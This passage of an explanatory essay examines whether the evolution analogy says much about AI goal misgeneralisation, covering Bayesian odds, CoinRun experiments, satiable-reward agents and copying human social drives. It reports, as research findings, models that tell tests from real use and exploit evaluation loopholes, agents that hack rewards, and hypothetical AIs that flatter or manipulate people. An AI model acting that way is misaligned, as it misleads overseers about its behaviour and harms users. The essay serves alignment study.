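Humans' departures from fitness are weak evidence about whether rewards could have instilled fitness as a standard. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, fewer than seven generations ago at 25 years each, so selection has had almost no time to act on minds that understand it. Most people still rarely think about it. A developer can start rewarding a model after it has learned the relevant concept, and the human case doesn't test that method.

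### Wolves, dogs and language models

Unlike natural selection, developers can test a model before they release it and retrain it if it does badly. Animal breeding may therefore be a closer analogy for training than evolution in the wild, as proposed in another online essay, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reached a similar view in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper about whether AI systems are evolving. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who fears that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish and deceptive AI systems. His worry differs from the one about contraception, which compares training with evolution, because he thinks natural selection is already acting on AI.

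The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more successors because of those traits. Boudry (2025), in an essay summarising the paper, agrees that AI systems meet all three. There are many models, new versions inherit features of old ones, and unsuccessful ones disappear from the market. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet most are friendly because for thousands of years people have refused to breed from dogs that bit them. Boudry argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that selection of AI is not blind.

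Boudry's test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. Cattle pass this test, but house cats only partly do, since most choose their own mates. AI models pass because people decide which ones to build and release. He also expects customers to favor safe models, as they did in aviation, where airlines that neglected safety lost business.

Neither example is entirely reassuring. Passengers on an unsafe plane want it to be safer, but some users of the flattering GPT-4o liked the flattery, so customers can select for a fault. Breeding also has unexpected effects, as with the mice that ran further each day but wouldn't work for a short run. Boudry notes that dogs still bite occasionally and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because breeders have never fully removed the traits that evolved in the wild. AI models don't have that wild ancestry, though they do learn from text written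 by people who have it. Boudry also agrees with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI systems ever competed and reproduced without human control, they might well evolve a desire for dominance.

A breeder can watch a dog in the kind of home where it will live, but a developer can't safely give a model control of an army to find out what it would do, and a capable model might not believe a simulation was real. Tests of more ordinary behaviour are running into a similar problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This problem didn't arise under natural selection, which had no tests separate from animals' actual lives.

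Pope is more optimistic about inspection. He listed eight methods for making models behave as intended and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that no combination of the two would fail badly. He thought ordinary engineering would fix any method that a new network design disrupted, except perhaps methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Developers can check this forecast by repeating old safety tests after each advance, which nobody could have done for natural selection.

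### How far should the human case move a belief?

These objections mostly concern how strong the human case is as evidence, which simple arithmetic can make more precise. Suppose there are two hypotheses about agents that people train with rewards. Under the first, divergence is common, and 60% of such agents will pursue something other than their designers' objective in new situations, while under the second it is rare, and only 10% will.

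Observing that humans depart from fitness should change the odds between these hypotheses only as far as one of them made the observation more likely. With $C$ for "common", $R$ for "rare" and $O$ for the observation, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(C \mid O)}{P(R \mid O)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(O \mid C)}{P(O \mid R)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds after the observation. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last one, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours $C$.

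Pope's argument implies that humans' departures from fitness are very weak evidence about how trained agents will behave. If selection could act only on genomes, and no ancestral mind had a concept of fitness, humans would almost certainly have ended up wanting things other than fitness, however well AI training works. The probability of that outcome might be 0.98 if divergence is common among trained agents and 0.95 if it is rare. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.03, so someone who began at 50% for "common" should move to 50.8%.

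Yudkowsky and Soares see more similarity between natural selection and training. On their view, if training usually produced the intended goals, selection would have had a better chance of producing humans who pursue fitness. Someone who agrees might give humans' departure from fitness a probability of 0.95 if trained agents usually diverge from the intended goals, and 0.60 if they usually don't. Observing that departure would then raise the belief that trained agents usually diverge from 50% to about 61%, which is still a modest change. If a researcher instead picked a trained agent at random and saw it diverge, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.10 by definition, and the belief would rise from 50% to about 86%.

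| Observation | Probability if divergence is common | Probability if it is rare | Belief in "common", from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans depart from fitness, on Pope's view | 0.98 | 0.95 | 50.8% |
| Humans depart from fitness, if training closely resembles selection | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61.3% |
| A randomly chosen trained agent diverges | 0.60 | 0.10 | 85.7% |
| A randomly chosen trained agent does not diverge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 30.8% |

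The probabilities in the first two rows are invented to show where the two sides disagree, and a reader could reasonably choose others. Both sides accept that humans use contraception, but they disagree about whether humans would still use it if AI training reliably produced the goals that designers intended.

The human case is much stronger evidence against a more extreme hypothesis, that a process which selects for a result always produces agents that want that result. If this were true, humans would almost certainly not use contraception, so one example is enough to refute it. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this when they called evolution an existence proof, and most of the critics accept that claim.

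The human example can't show how often divergence happens. The eight billion people alive are not separate tests, because they inherited nearly the same reward circuits from the same ancestors. Other animals add little evidence, since none of them could have understood fitness. If someone started by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and counted humans as a single fair test, their average estimate would rise from 50% to 67%, but any rate between about 16% and 99% would remain plausible. That estimate would also be for minds that arose as human minds did, and the rate for trained models may be quite different.

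The human case is more useful as a source of possible mechanisms, provided each is checked separately. Some depend on conditions that AI training may not share, such as a mind without the relevant concept or an author that can't intervene during a lifetime. Others seem to carry over. Red doors could mislead an agent just as sweetness misleads people when it no longer comes with energy. People also became much better at getting what they wanted, using methods that were unavailable to earlier animals. A model that gains new abilities after training might do the same.

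Some critics conclude that the analogy is obsolete because researchers can now study trained models directly instead of inferring their behaviour from evolution. Defenders answer that their argument never depended on evolution, which they use only as a familiar illustration. They argue that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals, so researchers can't tell from it which one a model has learned. This is a fair defence of the general argument, but it implies that the example of contraception adds little for someone who already accepts that argument.

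### Agents that missed the coin

In experiments on goal misgeneralisation, unlike in the human case, researchers know what the reward was and can change the training to see what happens. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and carried on to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The reward had been for reaching the coin, as intended, but the agents had learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, as Hubinger and colleagues had imagined with the red doors.

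This is much better evidence of a mechanism than contraception is. It doesn't depend on a disputed claim about what natural selection favoured, and the agent that failed was the same one that had been trained, which answers Pope's objection about cities and savannahs. The researchers also found that when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Designers can therefore largely prevent this failure by varying the coin's position, but they may never see a reason to do so unless they think of its position as a possible problem.

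The likelihood calculation applies to these experiments too. Langosco and colleagues built a situation in which two goals would earn the same reward, then separated them. An agent would quite probably fail such a test whether divergence was common or rare among trained agents, so the result can't be treated as a random sample of them. The same is true of the agent that collected keys and ignored chests. Both experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens and identify a condition that encourages it, but they don't measure how often it happens in systems that people use.

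Language models are harder to study because their rewards are seldom known to be correct. The goblin habit, for example, combined apparent misgeneralisation with a faulty reward. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread through training models on the outputs of earlier ones. Pope, a critic of the evolution argument, had reasoned from how training works and warned in 2023 that this practice could have unpredictable effects over time. He considered it riskier than advances in network design, and saw it as the closest thing in AI to human culture.

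*Shallow Beliefs* comes closer to a controlled test of how a language model generalises, because the instructions used in training affected whether reward hacking led to wider misalignment. The faulty reward alone therefore didn't determine how the models behaved elsewhere. A few sentences of instruction made a large difference, and animals shaped by natural selection could receive no such explanation of why they were being rewarded.

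## What can designers learn from the rewards that evolved?

Designers can use evolved rewards as working examples as well as warnings. Inborn rewards help most animals eat, avoid predators and find mates. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has suggested that AI designers should study how those rewards work. Engineers call such borrowing from nature biomimetic design, and it has already made AI more capable. Artificial neural networks were inspired by biological ones, and reinforcement learning grew out of research on animals.

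Miller hopes that it can also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Genes are far slower and simpler than the brains they build, and people may one day be far slower and simpler than their AI systems. Yet most brains still behave in ways that spread genes. He thinks this works partly because selection built separate rewards for food, mates, safety and so on, instead of one reward for fitness. A single reward would be hard to learn from, other animals could manipulate it, and the animal itself might find a short cut to it. Miller therefore wants designers to divide alignment into narrower problems. Designers of a childcare robot, for example, might borrow from the way people in small societies help to raise each other's children.

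An agent with separate rewards still needs some way to weigh them together, though. A reader of Miller's essay pointed out that choosing between television and the gym affects hunger, thirst, company and much else, but a person still ends up doing one or the other. An agent could also exploit an error in any one of the rewards.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed a more detailed programme. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and devote the rest to how to maximise it. He finds a similar imbalance in neuroscience. He is interested in human rewards because they sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms, which suggests that a reward function can produce these traits. He is planning for a hypothetical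 AI that learns much as a brain does, and he considers today's language models a different and easier problem.

### Why the fourth berry is worth less

Satiety is simpler to copy than compassion. A hungry person enjoys the first plate of pasta more than the second and may not want a third, but might still enjoy some fruit or a warm fire. Rolls calls this reward-specific satiety. Similarly, an animal that has recently learned to work for a food will stop once it has eaten its fill of it. But if the action has become a habit, the animal carries on even though the food is no longer rewarding.

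Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula. The body has a set point, or ideal level, for each variable it regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. The animal's drive $D$ measures how far its body is from all these set points, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

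$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m} \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Here $H_t$ is the body's state at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the level of variable $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how sharply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points.

Suppose that $n$ is 4, $m$ is 2, and an animal's blood sugar is 4 units too low while everything else is at its set point. Its drive is the square root of $4^4$, or 16. Eating a berry that supplies one unit reduces the shortfall to 3 and the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 7. The next three berries give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would raise blood sugar above its set point and give a reward of −1.

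Suppose the animal is also 2 units too cold. While its blood sugar is still 4 units low, warming up lowers the drive only from about 16.5 to 16, a reward of about 0.5. Once it has eaten four berries, warming up lowers the drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. In this model, other rewards become more valuable as hunger fades. This fits the observation that hungry animals show less interest in sex.

The total reward also has a limit. A hungry animal that is warm enough can earn at most 16 by returning to its set point. It can't earn more by getting hungry again, because it loses as much reward by getting hungry as it regains at the next meal. The rewards cancel in much the same way as the safe bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell. But if later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, an animal that starved for days before eating would also earn 16. Discounting solves this problem. Keramati and Gutkin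 prove that, with any discount factor below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted sum of the drive lowest.

The limit holds only if the animal judges its food correctly. Digestion is slow, so in the model the animal uses taste to estimate what a food will do for its body. If saccharin tastes as though it supplies one unit of sugar but supplies none, the animal stays 4 units short and every sip earns a reward of 7. The reward never runs out unless the animal learns to correct its estimate, as mice seem to do when they come to prefer sugar to a sweetener.

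An older experiment supports this separation between taste and need. Thirsty animals learned to work for water that they drank, but not for water sent straight into the stomach through a tube. When researchers supplied water by both routes, the total amount determined when the animals stopped. But the formula is a model of behaviour, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* acknowledges that it is unclear how to observe the drive function in a brain.

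### A satiable reward with a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether artificial agents could exploit rewards of this kind. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It received a reward for finishing and also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, which was 0.75 at the start, so relieving the needs could never earn more than 0.75 in one attempt.

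For comparison, Metoyer trained 20 other agents with a fixed bonus for each such event, which they could collect without limit. All of them learned to exploit the bonus, picking up the key about 297 times per attempt. None of the 40 agents with satiable rewards did this under the same training settings, and all 40 solved the task.

This protection depended on the training method. Many training programs rescale the learning signal in each batch of experience, which can make small rewards as influential as large ones. With rescaling on, 9 of 20 agents picked up and dropped the key repeatedly when their needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did so at 1/30. When needs grew even faster, the agents that did this lost reward overall, because they relieved one need while the other two stayed high. The total reward was still limited, but the agents hadn't learned the behaviour that would earn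 the most.

Metoyer then gave agents a button that reset all their needs to zero, rather like a drug that removes hunger without supplying food. These are the results with rescaling on and needs that grew by 1/160 per step:

| What the agent had | Agents that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 11 |
| Satiable rewards as well | 20 |
| Satiable rewards and a free reset button | 1 |
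| Satiable rewards and a button costing 0.01 per press | 3 |
| Satiable rewards and a button costing 0.1 per press | 20 |

An agent that pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task would have earned at least 1.46, about twice the most it could earn without finishing. So the reward function ranked the outcomes correctly, and the agents again failed to learn. The agents with a free button didn't even settle into pressing it constantly. Their behaviour stayed close to random, possibly because pressing the button removed the needs that would have rewarded them for opening the door.

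Satiety itself may have contributed little to the 20 successes in the second row. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly, which suggests that the benefit came from rewarding useful steps such as finding the key. The experiment also used simple grid worlds, and 9 of its 23 hypotheses failed, which Metoyer reports in full. It still shows that limiting the reward may not be enough if the agent can easily satisfy its needs directly. Most animals can't satisfy hunger that easily, so a designer who copied only the formula would leave out part of what makes satiety work.

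### Caring about people who aren't there

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, hopes to adapt two human rewards, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is the pleasure of thinking a friend is happy and the displeasure of thinking a friend is suffering. Approval Reward comes from believing that a friend or someone we admire thinks well of us.

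Evolved rewards respond to thoughts, whereas most designed rewards respond only to an agent's visible behaviour. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that such designed rewards teach the wrong lesson about dishonesty. The penalty for lying comes only when someone notices the lie, so an agent can learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. A person feels bad as soon as they know that a faraway friend is suffering, whether or not anyone is watching.

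Nobody knows how genes produce a reward like this. A child's brain has to learn the idea that a friend is unhappy, and the genes can't specify in advance which nerve cells will represent it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls this a symbol grounding problem. To solve it, Byrnes proposes that inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and touch train another part of the brain to recognise thoughts about people. This training happens when a person is present and stops when nobody is, but the trained part still responds to such thoughts, so people don't gradually learn to stop caring about absent friends. Byrnes describes these ideas as armchair hypotheses that need experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring.

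Even a correct account would leave the designer with hard choices. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently drugged, because the drugs would give them pleasure. Approval Reward might prevent this by making the AI proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes, but it could also produce an AI that flatters people or manipulates them into admiring it. He expects that some balance between the two would work but doesn't know what it is. Only a narrow range of penalties helped Singh and colleagues' thirsty agent, even though it had just two needs.

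The AI would also have to recognise whom to care about. It might be indifferent to people if its detectors were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too broad. Byrnes currently favours an AI that dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

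Others doubt that safety requires human-like motives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only need to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. If so, a designer could use rewards much simpler than compassion, provided they worked in those situations.

### When would copying be justified?

The animals alive today are a biased sample of those that evolved. Suppose that 1,000 lineages evolved a strong reward for exploring and 990 of them wandered into danger and died out. A biologist who saw only the other ten might conclude that curiosity is safe. Miller makes a similar point about evolved rewards in general, and takes the enormous number of failures behind them as a reason for caution about AI. One of his readers replied that natural selection solves every problem through a huge number of failures, including problems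 that an engineer would find easy. The number of failures is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to design a good reward. But researchers can't tell how reliable a reward is from the survivors alone. They have to count the failures too, as Metoyer did by training many agents with and without the same reward.

Evolution favored rewards that helped genes spread, whether or not they were good for anyone. Human social drives include compassion, but also spite and a desire for status. Byrnes says designers can choose which drives to copy, and he would leave out the pleasure of seeing enemies suffer. But he acknowledges that the drives may be hard to separate. If people understand others by briefly simulating their feelings, an AI that never felt spite might not fully understand a spiteful person.

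A good motive might also depend on circumstances that the designer doesn't copy. People may be honest partly because others could catch them lying, a risk that would matter little to an AI far more powerful than anyone around it. Byrnes thinks pride can keep people honest without this risk, since they care how they would look even to a fictional character, but he believes this happens only under certain conditions. Researchers could test whether agents with a copied social reward still treat others well when the others can't detect, reward or punish what they do. They would need to repeat the test as the agents became more capable.

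A copied reward would also have to work in a learner that it didn't evolve with. The novelty reward that helped Singh and colleagues' forgetful bird would have been unnecessary for a bird with a better memory. The task matters too. When Metoyer trained new agents with satiable rewards on a second task, they picked up the key repeatedly at first, but almost all of them had stopped by the end of training, unlike many of the agents in the main task. Byrnes agrees that human social drives developed in human bodies and cultures, and that the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI. He therefore wants to copy the principle and adjust the details. That is reasonable, but evolution's long testing applies to the original details, so the adjusted version needs its own tests. A strong case for copying a reward would show that it works across several kinds of learner and task, even when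 the agent can easily satisfy the reward without doing what the designer wants.

Differences between people could provide some evidence before anyone builds such an agent. Everyone has roughly the same inborn drives, but some people are scrupulously honest and others exploit anyone they can. Byrnes plans to study whether variation in personality comes from differences in the strength of these drives. If researchers could trace part of that variation to particular drives, they would learn which drive strengths tend to produce kindness and how often they fail to.
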